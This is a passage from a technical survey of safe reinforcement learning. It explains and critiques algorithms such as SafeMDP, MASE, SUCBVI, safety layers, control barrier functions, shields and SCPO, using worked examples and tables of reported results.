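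| SNO-MDP, no early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

None of the methods took an unsafe action. SNO-MDP's advantage comes from early stopping, since without it the algorithm did worse than SafeExpOpt-MDP. SafeMDP came last because it ignores reward. Wachi and Sui report one figure per method and no measure of spread, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.78 may not mean much. They also set β to 2, so their safety theorem doesn't cover these runs.

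### When safe ground becomes unsafe

A solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole can be safe in a place now and lose power there a few hours later, because sunlight and shadow move across the ground. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) adapts SafeMDP to such conditions. Its Gaussian process covers both place and time, so recent measurements count for more than old ones, and the rover measures the risk at every step.

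They also assume a second constant, Lₜ, which limits how fast the risk at any place can change. A cell's risk test result is therefore valid only for a limited time. If the threshold is 25 and a cell's risk is at most 18 now and can rise by up to 3 per step, the rover can rely on that cell for two steps but not three.

This complicates the requirement that the rover be able to return, because the places it could return to may become unsafe in the meantime. The rover needs a move to a state that will be safe at the next step, so the algorithm would need the next safe set to work out the current one. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar replace the next safe set with a more cautious one, which contains only the states guaranteed to still be safe at the next step, given the latest measurements and the two Lipschitz constants.

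Looking one move ahead can't rule out every trap. Suppose a rover is surrounded by darkness on a patch of sunlight that will shrink to nothing over five steps. It has a safe next move until the patch is nearly gone, and then it has none. The safety theorem applies only while the algorithm can find a certified next state.

The algorithm never failed in tests on 100 randomly generated 20-by-20 grids, while a version that ignored changes over time failed on 36. A second test used five images of a square kilometre near the lunar south pole, with interpolation between them to get 200 time steps over about 15 days. The algorithm again took no unsafe actions, while the other version took 17. However, the algorithm was very cautious and recognised only 24% of the safe cells as safe.

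Interpolating between images makes the light change smoothly, which suits the algorithm. On the real Moon, a ridge's shadow could cross a cell between two images. The paper explicitly excludes hazards that appear suddenly from one step to the next, and all-or-nothing hazards such as cliffs and rocks.

### Exploring with an emergency stop

The methods so far require the agent to know where its actions lead. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues drop this requirement in MASE, their algorithm for thresholds that change over time. MASE relies instead on the emergency stop described earlier, which returns the agent to the start.

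MASE needs an estimate μ(s, a) of the risk of each action and an error bound Γ(s, a), such that with probability at least 1 − ξ the true risk is within Γ(s, a) of the estimate for all states and actions. In state s at step t, the agent may take only actions with

μ(s, a) + Γ(s, a) ≤ τₜ

If it arrives in a state where no action passes, it makes an emergency stop before anything unsafe happens. The action that led there then receives a negative reward,

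−κ / minₐ Γ(s′, a)

where s′ is the state in which it had to stop and κ is a constant. Early in training, the error bounds are wide and many stops are unnecessary, so the penalty is small. With κ = 1, it is 2 if the smallest error bound is 0.5, and 100 if it is 0.01. As the estimates improve, the algorithm recalculates the penalties that it has stored. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method can then maximise the adjusted reward, and it learns to avoid situations that end in a stop.

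If the error bounds are valid, the agent respects every threshold with probability at least 1 − ξ, including during training. The proof assumes that an emergency stop works in every state, so it requires no lookahead and none of the previous section's work on potentially unsafe states. This assumption is reasonable for a slow rover with a person nearby, but not for a car at speed 3 with two free cells in front of a wall, which can't stop in time.

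MASE has two versions. In one, the risk is a known function of a weighted sum of known features, and the agent only has to learn the weights. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, after an initial period, the average reward this version loses per episode shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T episodes. The other version predicts risk with a Gaussian process and learns its policy with a neural network.

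Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues tested the second version of MASE on two Safety Gym tasks, with a cost of 1 for every unsafe step and a budget of 20 per episode. The threshold at each step was the remaining budget. MASE stayed within the budget in every episode, while Sootla and colleagues' method exceeded it in some. Three other standard methods exceeded it repeatedly, even after training. But MASE's final policies earned less reward than the other methods' policies. The researchers attribute this to frequent emergency stops, which kept the agent from exploring.

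This test is a weak measure of how well the Gaussian process predicts danger. No step can cost more than 1, so every action is allowed while at least 1 remains in the budget. Once the budget is gone, an action is allowed only if its predicted cost plus the error bound is zero or less. This will rarely happen, so the episode stops. An agent that counted its unsafe steps and stopped at 20 would also never exceed the budget. A test with a fixed threshold at every step is more informative, and MASE reportedly had no violations in such a test on a grid.

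### If the smoothness bound is wrong

All these guarantees depend on numbers that someone has to supply before the agent starts. In the row of cells, suppose the slope can change by 8° from one cell to the next, but the designer has set L to 5°. A perfect measurement of 19° at one cell then gives a bound of 24° for its neighbour, so the rover drives there, but the actual slope is 27°.

The bound on how sharply the risk function varies is harder to choose. Formally, it limits the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a set of functions that the kernel defines. Roughly, the norm is larger when the function changes more abruptly than expected under the kernel. The proofs use this bound to set the width of the confidence intervals.

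Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined what happens when these intervals are wrong. They studied SafeOpt, a method for tuning machines by trying only safe settings. SafeMDP takes its intervals, risk test and expanders from SafeOpt, and adds the requirements that the agent be able to reach a state and return from it. Fiedler and colleagues point out that every implementation they know of, including the rover experiment of Turchetta and colleagues, replaces the theoretical value of β with a convenient constant. The safety guarantee then no longer holds, and they asked whether accidents also result.

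In one experiment, SafeOpt ran 10,000 times on a single randomly generated function. With intervals of two standard deviations in each direction, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs, even though it had a valid Lipschitz constant. With intervals from a modern theorem and the correct norm, no run was unsafe. There were 1,338 unsafe runs when the norm was set to 2.5 instead of its true value of 10. The theorem would have allowed about 100 if the norm had been correct.

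The exact rates would differ for other functions. A separate test used 100 generated functions, with 10,000 sets of measurements for each. On average, the function strayed more than two standard deviations from the prediction in 27% of the sets, but the rate varied greatly between functions. Unlike SafeOpt, a rover also can't jump directly to any setting. But it relies on the same intervals, so a run without accidents on one map of Mars is weak evidence that fixed intervals are safe elsewhere.

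SNO-MDP's theoretical intervals are also too narrow, even if the norm is right. Suppose the norm is 2 and the formula's noise term is 5. The theorem that Wachi and Sui cite, as Fiedler and colleagues state it, requires 2 + 5 = 7 standard deviations in each direction. Wachi and Sui instead square the norm, add the noise term and take the square root of the sum, which gives √(4 + 5) = 3. Without the square root, the intervals would be wide enough as long as the norm is at least 1.

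Choosing a very large norm bound to be safe doesn't work well either, because the intervals may become so wide that the agent can't certify anything new. Fiedler and colleagues also argue that nobody knows how to derive a reasonable bound from what engineers usually know about a machine, so a user can't tell which values would be cautious.

They propose to remove the Gaussian process from the safety check. Their algorithm, LoSBO, needs only the Lipschitz constant and a bound E on the measurement error. If it has measured a risk of y at s′, it certifies every s with

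y + E + L d(s, s′) ≤ τ

The true risk at s′ is at most y + E, so the risk at s is at most the left-hand side. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty, not just with high probability. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose where to measure next, but a poor prediction now only slows exploration. The same change should work in SafeMDP, since the requirements to reach a state and return don't depend on how the algorithm certifies that the state is safe. However, the proof of complete exploration no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can get stuck in unusual cases, though they saw none in their experiments.

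Other researchers have kept the norm and tried to estimate it from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this during the search. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) goes further and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. It also argues that LoSBO only replaces one unknown number with two others, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm.

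The objection is fair about estimation. Measurements cannot rule out a narrow spike between them, so any estimate of either number needs an assumption about the unmeasured places. However, a Lipschitz constant has a physical meaning. An engineer can discuss how quickly a slope may change from one metre to the next, but would struggle to say anything about a norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or accurate simulations, and say that users have to judge in each case whether they can trust it.

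Cliffs remain a problem for both approaches. L would have to be at least 50° per cell to allow for a jump from 10° to 60° between neighbouring cells. With a threshold of 25°, the rover could then never certify a neighbouring cell as safe, even from a perfectly flat one, and would stay where it started.

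## Learning when some violations are unavoidable

A rover can extend its map safely if it starts on ground it knows to be safe and the terrain changes gradually. Without both advantages, no agent can guarantee that it will avoid every unsafe state. Suppose a robot faces two identical doors, one leading to a charging station and the other to a stairwell. If it always tries the left door first, it falls in any building where the stairwell is on the left. If it chooses at random, it still falls at least half the time in some buildings. Waiting outside is also an action, and the robot has no proof that it is safe.

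*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) considers a related problem, in which a learner picks a new point each round while the constraints slowly change. Its method achieves zero violation but needs a known safe starting point, because otherwise the first choice might be unsafe.

Xiong and colleagues don't make such an assumption, so they try to slow the growth of total violation instead of preventing it. They assume that a feasible policy exists and give the agent the threshold, but not the policy.

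### Regret and total violation

An agent could keep its violations low by finding one harmless routine and repeating it forever, so a second measure has to track the reward it gives up. Suppose the agent runs K episodes of H steps each, T = HK steps in all, and follows policy πₖ in episode k. Its regret is

R(K) = Σₖ [ V*(s₁) − V^πₖ(s₁) ]

where s₁ is the starting state and V* is the value of the best feasible policy. Write Viol(K) for the total violation, the sum of (c(sₜ) − τ)₊ over all T steps. If both totals grow more slowly than T, the agent eventually does almost as well as the best safe policy and is almost always safe.

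Regret can be negative here. If the best safe policy earns 6 per episode and the agent earns 9 by taking an unsafe shortcut, the regret for that episode is −3. Low regret early in training may therefore result from violations, so regret and violations are hard to interpret separately.

### How SUCBVI learns what is unsafe

The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, SUCBVI, adds safety to UCBVI, a standard method that explores by overestimating the value of rarely tried actions. It takes the rewards as known and learns the risks and transitions. Before each episode, it goes through four steps:

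1. It averages the risk measurements for each state to get ĉ(s), then subtracts a margin that shrinks with the number of visits N(s). The state counts as unsafe only if ĉ(s) − √( 2 log(SK/ξ) / N(s) ) > τ, where S is the number of states and ξ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.
2. It lists the next states it has seen after each action at each step. It treats any transition it has never seen as impossible.
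3. It runs the backward recursion for potentially unsafe states on these two estimates, and removes every action that could lead into the resulting set.
4. It plans for the highest reward with the remaining actions, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

It then follows the plan for one episode and updates its records. At the start, it has no evidence that any state is unsafe, so it allows every action.

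With high probability, the estimate in the first step is below the true risk. When this holds, the algorithm never removes a safe action, and the best feasible policy always stays among its options. But the low estimate also means that the algorithm needs a lot of evidence before it avoids a danger. With 25 states, 20,000 episodes and ξ = 0.005, log(SK/ξ) is about 18.4. If a room has risk 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the measurements average to the true risk, the agent has to enter the room 148 times before it counts as unsafe, which adds up to a violation of 148 × 0.5 = 74. A room with risk 0.6 takes about 3,700 visits, because a smaller excess is harder to detect, and adds about 370 to the violation.

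The agent can take even longer to identify indirect dangers. Suppose the only way into the first room is a ramp that leads there with probability 1%. The agent will use the ramp about 14,800 times before it has made its 148 visits. If it already knows the room is unsafe, a single slip into the room is enough to rule out the ramp.

The Gaussian-process methods of the previous section make the opposite choice.

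| | SafeMDP and SNO-MDP | SUCBVI |
|---|---|---|
| An unvisited state counts as | Unsafe, until nearby measurements show otherwise | Safe, until measurements in that state show otherwise |
| End of the risk interval used | Upper | Lower |
| Required in advance | A safe starting set, smooth risk, known results of actions | A feasible policy exists, and every episode restarts from s₁ |
| Typical mistake | Leaving safe ground unexplored | Entering unsafe states |

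SUCBVI could not simply switch to the upper end. With nothing certified at the start, it would have no permitted action.

### What the upper bounds mean

Xiong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

R(K) = Õ( √(H³SAT) ) and Viol(K) = Õ( √(ST) + S²AH² )

where A is the number of actions and Õ hides constant and logarithmic factors.

The final conference version gives the regret bound as √(H³SAT) in its abstract and conclusion but as √(H²SAT) in Theorem 4.2. With one correction, the proof supports the larger bound. SUCBVI keeps separate transition counts for each step of the episode, but the proof leaves out the sum over steps when adding up the bonuses. Including this sum multiplies the bound by √H, a factor of 10 for episodes of 100 steps. The smaller bound would be right if the transition rules were the same at every step and the algorithm pooled its counts across steps.

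The first term of the violation bound comes from states that the agent wrongly considers safe. The violation on each visit to such a state is at most the width of its risk interval, which shrinks like 1/√N after N visits. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N, so the total violation at one state grows no faster than √N. The total over all states is largest when the T steps are spread evenly over the S states, which makes it proportional to S × √(T/S) = √(ST).

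The second term comes from surprises. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, with at most S next states each, and each transition can surprise the agent only once. A surprise may spoil the rest of the episode, which is at most H steps, so surprises spoil at most S²AH² steps in total. This bound is very pessimistic. With 25 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it allows for 25,000 surprises, but there can be at most 1,000 if every action has only one possible result.

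The table shows what √(ST) means for 25 states, leaving out the hidden factors and the surprises. It assumes that each unsafe step exceeds the threshold by 0.5.

| Steps T | √(ST) | Average violation per step | Unsafe steps | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.0005 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

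Making violations ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps, and the total violation keeps rising. With 20,000 episodes and ξ = 0.005, the factors in the proof would multiply the totals by about 24. For 10,000 steps, the bound then exceeds the total violation of an agent that is unsafe at every step.

The result is much better if every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed gap m. The bound is then

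Viol(K) = Õ( S/m + S²AH² )

Detecting an excess of m takes a number of visits proportional to 1/m², and each visit adds m, so the total violation per state is proportional to 1/m. Xiong and colleagues describe this bound as independent of T, but it includes the factor log(SK/ξ), where K is the number of episodes. This factor grows very slowly, from 18.4 at 20,000 episodes to 25.3 at 20 million. The bound would be constant if the margin depended on the number of visits to a state instead of the planned number of episodes.

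### What no algorithm can avoid

Xiong and colleagues also prove that √(ST) is the best possible rate in general. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 in every problem, then in some problem its expected violation is at least a constant times √(ST).

The proof uses n rooms, with n proportional to S. The first room is safe but earns nothing. All the others earn 1 per step and exceed the threshold by a small amount m. In alternative versions of the problem, one of the others is exactly at the threshold, so it is safe and the best policy goes there. An agent that never checks the other rooms has no violations, but it misses all the reward in the alternative versions. Checking n rooms takes about n/m² visits and adds about n/m to the total violation. The proof sets m to about √(n/T), so that checking takes up the whole run, and the total violation is then about √(nT). This is consistent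 with the better bound for a fixed gap, because here the gap m shrinks as the run gets longer.

Xiong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret. They construct problems that are easy without a safety constraint, because an unsafe state clearly gives the most reward. Once the constraint rules that state out, the agent has to compare many safe options that give almost the same reward. Any algorithm that keeps its violations low enough then has a regret of at least a constant times √(HST) in one of these problems. The upper bound grows at the same rate in S and T but is larger by a factor of H√A, which is 20 for 10 steps and 4 actions.

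### The grid experiment

Xiong and colleagues tested SUCBVI for 20,000 episodes on a grid with 25 states and four directions of movement. Costs were 0 or 1, and the threshold was 0.5. They compared it with UCBVI, which ignores safety, and with three methods that limit the expected total cost: OptCMDP-bonus, Optpess and Triple-Q. They kept the grid small because one of these methods must solve a large linear program in every episode.

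SUCBVI's reward approached that of the best safe policy. UCBVI approached the higher reward available without a constraint, and the other three approached the best reward under a limit on expected cost. The paper shows the results only as curves, without numbers for the final rewards or violations.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because all the methods used a threshold of 0.5. For a limit on total cost, this presumably allows an average of half an unsafe step per episode, so a method could take 10,000 unsafe steps in 20,000 episodes without exceeding it. The experiment therefore confirms that the two constraints lead to different behaviour, but a fairer test of SUCBVI would give the other methods a limit of zero.

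The experiment probably also used smaller bonuses than the theorem requires. Under the theorem's formula, an action the agent took at the same step in all 20,000 episodes would still have a bonus of about a quarter of the highest possible total reward. An algorithm with errors that large could hardly have settled on the best safe policy.

### Exploring before the reward is known

Sometimes the agent has to explore before anyone has decided what it should do. A warehouse robot, for example, might learn its way around first and receive its delivery tasks later. Xiong and colleagues' second algorithm, SRF-UCRL, explores without rewards and must then be able to produce a good and nearly safe policy for any reward function.

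It uses the same optimistic estimates of risk as SUCBVI, but it plans for uncertainty instead of reward. For an action that it has tried N times and still considers safe, the uncertainty at step t is

Wₜ(s, a) = min{ H, 2H√(2ℓ/N) + SHℓ/N + Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) max_b Wₜ₊₁(s′, b) }

where P̂ is the estimated transition probability, ℓ grows slowly with N, and b ranges over the actions that still look safe in s′. The first term inside the braces after H covers errors in the estimated probabilities. The next covers transitions that the agent has never seen. After 1,000 tries, it has almost certainly seen any next state with a probability of 1%, but it still has a 37% chance of having missed one with a probability of 0.1%. The last term carries over the uncertainty of later steps.

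In each episode, the agent follows the policy with the highest uncertainty. It stops when the uncertainty at the start is at most ε/2. With high probability, the policy it then computes for any reward function earns within ε of the best safe policy and has an expected violation of at most ε per episode. With ε = 0.1 and violations of 0.5 each, this bound allows one unsafe step in every five episodes on average.

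The number of episodes it needs is

K = Õ( ( S²AH²/ε + H⁴SA/ε² ) ( log(1/ξ) + S ) )

Without the first term, this is the bound for RF-UCRL, the method without safety constraints that SRF-UCRL extends. For 25 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the first term adds only 2.5%, but the total is about 3 billion episodes before including the hidden factors.

In a test with 11 states and 5 actions, Xiong and colleagues ran both algorithms 100 times for 500 episodes each. The expected violation fell to zero for SRF-UCRL's policies but not for RF-UCRL's. SRF-UCRL therefore performed much better in practice than the bound suggests, at least on a very small problem.

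### Starting with more knowledge

Other methods avoid violations during learning by assuming that the agent knows more at the start. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that the agent knows one safe action in every state. They also assume that risk is a linear function of known features, and that the agent can choose actions anywhere between the safe one and any other (the set of features is "star-convex").

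For example, suppose the known safe action has a risk of 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, and no action can have a risk above 1. An action 20% of the way towards an untested one has a risk of at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, so the agent can try it safely. If the agent learns from such trials that the untested action has a risk of 0.4, it can go two-thirds of the way. This method suits actions such as setting a steering angle or a motor's power. It doesn't work on a grid, where there is no action between "left" and "up", and Xiong and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't apply to their problem.

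*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) assumes that the agent knows which next states each action can lead to and starts with a small network of states and actions known to be safe. It doesn't need a known safe action in every state. These assumptions rule out the unexpected transitions that account for the second term in SUCBVI's bound. The paper still requires star-convexity, which *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) drops. The later method still relies on prior knowledge of safe behaviour.

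Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, consider again an agent that knows no safe policy. Their algorithm, SVAE, works much like SUCBVI but also learns the rewards, and it allows risk to depend on the action and the step. The agent must then learn SAH separate risks instead of S, so the violation bound grows from √(ST) to √(SAHT), plus the same term for surprises. The threshold applies to an action's average cost, so an action that counts as safe may occasionally have a high cost.

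Their main contribution is to separate two reasons why a problem can be hard. One is the variance V of the total reward, taken for the safe policy where it is largest. The other is the difficulty D of identifying unsafe actions. An action that exceeds the threshold by 0.5 contributes 1/0.5² = 4 to D. An action that leads with probability 1% to a state whose only action has that excess contributes 4/0.01 = 400, for the same reason that the ramp took a hundred times as many tries as the room. Slightly simplified, the regret is

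R(K) = Õ( √(SAHKV) + S√( AH³ min{K, D} ) + S²AH² )

If the reward of every safe policy is deterministic, V is zero, and for a given problem the regret grows only logarithmically. A safety constraint can therefore make learning easier by ruling out routes with random results. Zuo and colleagues also prove a lower bound in which both difficulties appear. Even when V is zero, an agent loses reward while it learns which actions are safe.

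### What a slowly growing total is worth

A total violation that grows like √T has no upper limit, and even the bound for a fixed gap allows many violations in every unsafe state. Xiong and colleagues recommend their approach for robots and self-driving cars, where a single step can be disastrous, but a car that had to enter a deadly state 148 times before learning to avoid it would be useless. The model also starts every episode from s₁, which is impossible after an accident that destroys the car.

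The bounds also do not limit the size of any single violation, which is capped only because risk is at most 1. SUCBVI has no stopping point at which its policy is certified safe. SRF-UCRL does stop, but its final policy may still have a small expected violation.

The lower bound is a partial defence of SUCBVI, because it shows that a better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem. If accidents are irreversible, the designer has to supply more information, such as a safe starting area, a limit on how fast risk changes or a safe action in every state. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues name planetary exploration and medical treatment as applications where researchers demand safety even during learning. SUCBVI is unsuitable for both unless it learns in a simulator.

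In a simulator, violations only use up computing time, so the final policy's safety is what matters. This makes SRF-UCRL's guarantee more relevant there than SUCBVI's. But SRF-UCRL's guarantee applies only to the simulated world, and training there does not teach the policy to avoid hazards that the simulator leaves out.

Outside simulators, the total violation is a sensible measure when violations are minor and their costs add up. A warehouse robot that bumps into a shelf may only have to back up and lose a few seconds. If it bumps into something 10,000 times in its first million steps, the operator can compare the cost of those collisions with the cost of mapping the warehouse beforehand.

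A designer can also set the threshold well short of real danger. If a robot counts coming within 50 centimetres of a person as a violation, and a separate brake stops it at 20 centimetres, the violations during learning are near misses. The brake has to work every time, including in states the robot has never visited.

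## Enforcing the constraint on neural-network policies

SUCBVI counts the agent's visits to each state, and the backward recursion stores a list of safe actions for every state. Neither works for a legged robot, which almost never visits exactly the same state twice because its state consists of dozens of continuous joint angles, speeds and sensor readings. Researchers therefore use a neural network as the policy. The network takes the state as input and outputs an action, such as a torque for each motor, and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward.

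A neural-network policy uses the same weights to choose the action in every state, so an update that makes the robot safer in one state can make it less safe in another. Designers also cannot check every state before the robot moves. They can add a filter that checks each action before the robot takes it and changes the action if necessary, or they can train the network to respect the limit.

### The nearest safe action

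Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer after the policy network. The layer predicts the risk one step ahead with a model that is linear in the action:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa

Here the action a is a list of numbers, such as one per motor. A small second network outputs g(s), which lists how much each number raises the risk in state s.

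If the policy proposes action μ, the layer finds the closest action with an acceptable predicted risk:

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c(s) + g(s)ᵀa ≤ τ

If μ already meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest acceptable action lies exactly on the limit. The shortest way there is to move directly against the slopes, so the answer has the form a = μ − λg(s). Substituting this into c(s) + g(s)ᵀa = τ and solving for λ gives

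λ = ( c(s) + g(s)ᵀμ − τ )₊ / ( g(s)ᵀg(s) )

where the plus sign makes λ zero if no correction is necessary.

Suppose a robot has one motor, the predicted risk of an action a is 0.5 + 2a, and the limit is 1.5. If the policy proposes a = 1, the predicted risk is 2.5, which is 1 too high. Then λ = 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25, and the corrected action is 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which has a predicted risk of exactly 1.5.

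With several limits, the layer calculates λ for each and applies only the largest correction. This can fail in a corner. If the policy proposes moving 1 metre east and 1 metre north, but walls limit each movement to 0.5 metres, the layer shortens one movement and leaves the other at 1 metre. Dalal and colleagues saw no such problems in their tests. They suggest that designers can combine two walls into a single limit on the distance to the nearer one.

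"Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces" tested the layer on four simulated tasks: moving a ball towards a changing target in one or three dimensions, and flying a spaceship to a target through a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Over ten training runs per task, no evaluation episode with the layer ended in a violation. Without it, many did, even when the reward included a penalty for approaching the boundary. In the spaceship tasks, only the policies with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls before they found it.

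The count of zero violations excludes those during data collection. To train the risk model, Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending if the ball or spaceship crossed a boundary. On a real machine, the data would have to come from existing logs, or a backup controller would have to take over before a violation occurred.

The layer also checks only the next step. For the car at speed 3 with 2 free cells, braking avoids a crash at the next step, so the layer would allow the car to enter that state. Dalal and colleagues account for inertia by setting the limit slightly inside the real boundary, with a margin of 5% of the corridor's width for the spaceship. When speeds vary, a fixed margin is too restrictive at low speeds. The car needs 6 free cells to stop from its top speed, so a margin that is safe at that speed would also keep a slow car 6 cells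 from the wall.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function provides a margin that depends on the whole state, including speed. It is a function h(s) that is at least zero wherever the agent may be, and the filter allows only actions with

h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s)

where η is between 0 and 1. Each step can use up at most a fraction η of the remaining margin. After t steps, the margin is at least (1 − η)ᵗ h(s₀), so it never falls below zero.

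For the car, the number of free cells minus v(v − 1)/2 is a valid barrier function, because braking leaves it unchanged and so always satisfies the inequality. At speed 1 with 4 free cells, h is 4. Holding the speed reduces it to 3, and accelerating reduces it to 1. With η = 0.5, h must be at least 2 after the next step, so the filter allows the car to hold its speed but not to accelerate, even though it could still stop in time after accelerating. With η = 1, the filter allows both. The number of free cells alone is not a valid barrier function, because it can still be positive when a crash is already unavoidable.

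Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, use such a filter throughout learning. They model the agent's motion as

s′ = f(s) + B(s)a + d(s)

An engineer supplies f and B, which may be inaccurate, and a Gaussian process learns the error d from data. The filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while satisfying the barrier inequality for the worst-case d in its confidence interval.

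In one test, the engineer's model overstated a pendulum's mass and length by 40%, but the pendulum never left its permitted range of 1 radian either side of upright during learning. In another, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line. The filter kept the cars at least 2 metres apart in every trial, while without it almost all trials had collisions, even late in training.

Cheng and colleagues state that the agent stays in the safe set with a chosen probability, such as 95%. But their interval of two standard deviations has about a 95% chance of containing the true value for a single prediction, so a guarantee for a whole run needs wider intervals. They also assume that a valid h is already known, and they acknowledge that finding one is difficult.

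### Shields built from a formal model

Some safety rules concern sequences of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

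The designer writes these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". The designer also supplies a finite model of everything the environment might do. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment can choose any behaviour the model allows. It computes the winning region W, which contains the states from which the controller can keep to the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The resulting filter, called a shield, allows an action only if

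s′ ∈ W for every next state s′ that the model allows

This uses the same logic as the backward recursion but adds a record of recent valve movements to the state. The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could bring the level to 99.

The tank's level is continuous, but the model only has to distinguish the levels that matter for the rules. It can also leave out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which is what the agent is trying to learn. The shield therefore works with any learning algorithm, including one that uses a neural network. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only when some environment consistent with the model could cause a violation after it.

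| Filter | Condition on each action | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | Predicted c(s′) ≤ τ | Data for a one-step risk model that is linear in the action |
| Barrier function | h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s) | A model of the motion with error bounds, and a valid h |
| Shield | s′ ∈ W for every possible s′ | A finite model covering everything the environment might do |

### Training the network to respect the limit

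State-wise constrained policy optimisation (SCPO), the method of Zhao and colleagues that limits the expected highest cost in a run, needs no filter and no model of the robot's motion. It turns the highest cost into a sum, so that standard learning methods can handle it. The state includes the highest cost so far, M, and each step incurs a charge only if it raises that maximum:

D = max{ c − M, 0 }

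SCPO tracks how much each step's cost raises the highest cost so far in the run, starting from zero. If the costs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the increases are 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the highest cost, 0.5. SCPO then restricts each update much as CPO does, by keeping a cautious estimate of the new policy's expected total increase below a limit w.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected highest cost stays within w if each update solves its optimisation problem exactly. To allow for estimation error, the proof adds a safety term to the predicted charges. With their settings, this term is about 200 times the largest difference that the new policy's choice of action makes to expected future charges in any state. They set the limit to zero in all their experiments. The safety term alone would exceed that limit unless the difference is also zero, so the experiments test a practical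 approximation rather than the theorem.

Even the exact guarantee is weaker than the almost-sure constraint. Suppose a policy has no cost in 99 runs out of 100 and reaches a cost of 10 in the other. Its expected highest cost is 0.1, so it satisfies a limit of w = 0.1, but it breaks a step-wise threshold of 0.2 in 1% of runs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain possible after training and recommend adding a separate safety monitor in critical applications. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a successor, presents a method intended to satisfy the limit with high probability instead of on average.

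The SCPO experiments covered 14 tasks in which simulated robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards or pillars. The table shows the average cost per episode in five of these tasks after training.

| Task | No constraint | CPO | Safety layer | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.541 | 0.294 | 0.868 | 0.143 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.481 | 0.566 | 1.526 | 0.259 |
| Swimming robot, 1 hazard | 0.533 | 0.412 | 10.037 | 0.074 |
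| Two-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.327 | 0.178 | 0.986 | 0.055 |
| Drone, 1 hazard | 0.309 | 0.071 | 0.004 | 0.042 |

SCPO had the lowest cost in four of these tasks, and its reward was at most about 7% below the unconstrained reward. Its cost did not reach zero. Each step in contact with a pillar adds 1 to the cost, and the robot among eight pillars still touched one for an average of a quarter of a step per episode. Each figure is an average of only two training runs.

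The safety layer did best on the drone task but worse than no constraint on three of the others. Zhao and colleagues blame its linear model, which becomes inaccurate when a robot's movements are highly nonlinear.

### Comparing methods on the same tasks

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared five methods on six tasks. None of the methods used a known model of the robot. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running but had a speed limit. In another, a car had to reach its destination without hitting other vehicles or leaving the road. The table shows the results after training.

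| Method | Running: reward | Running: unsafe steps | Driving: reward | Driving: unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1,382 | 95.34% | 0.80 | 3.81% |
| Safety layer | 936 | 12.73% | 0.73 | 2.59% |
| Recovery RL | 966 | 15.10% | 0.78 | 2.83% |
| Lagrangian | 897 | 27.17% | 0.74 | 1.85% |
| Feasible actor-critic | 979 | 1.07% | 0.69 | 0.66% |
| Unrolling safety layer | 966 | 0.63% | 0.73 | 0.85% |

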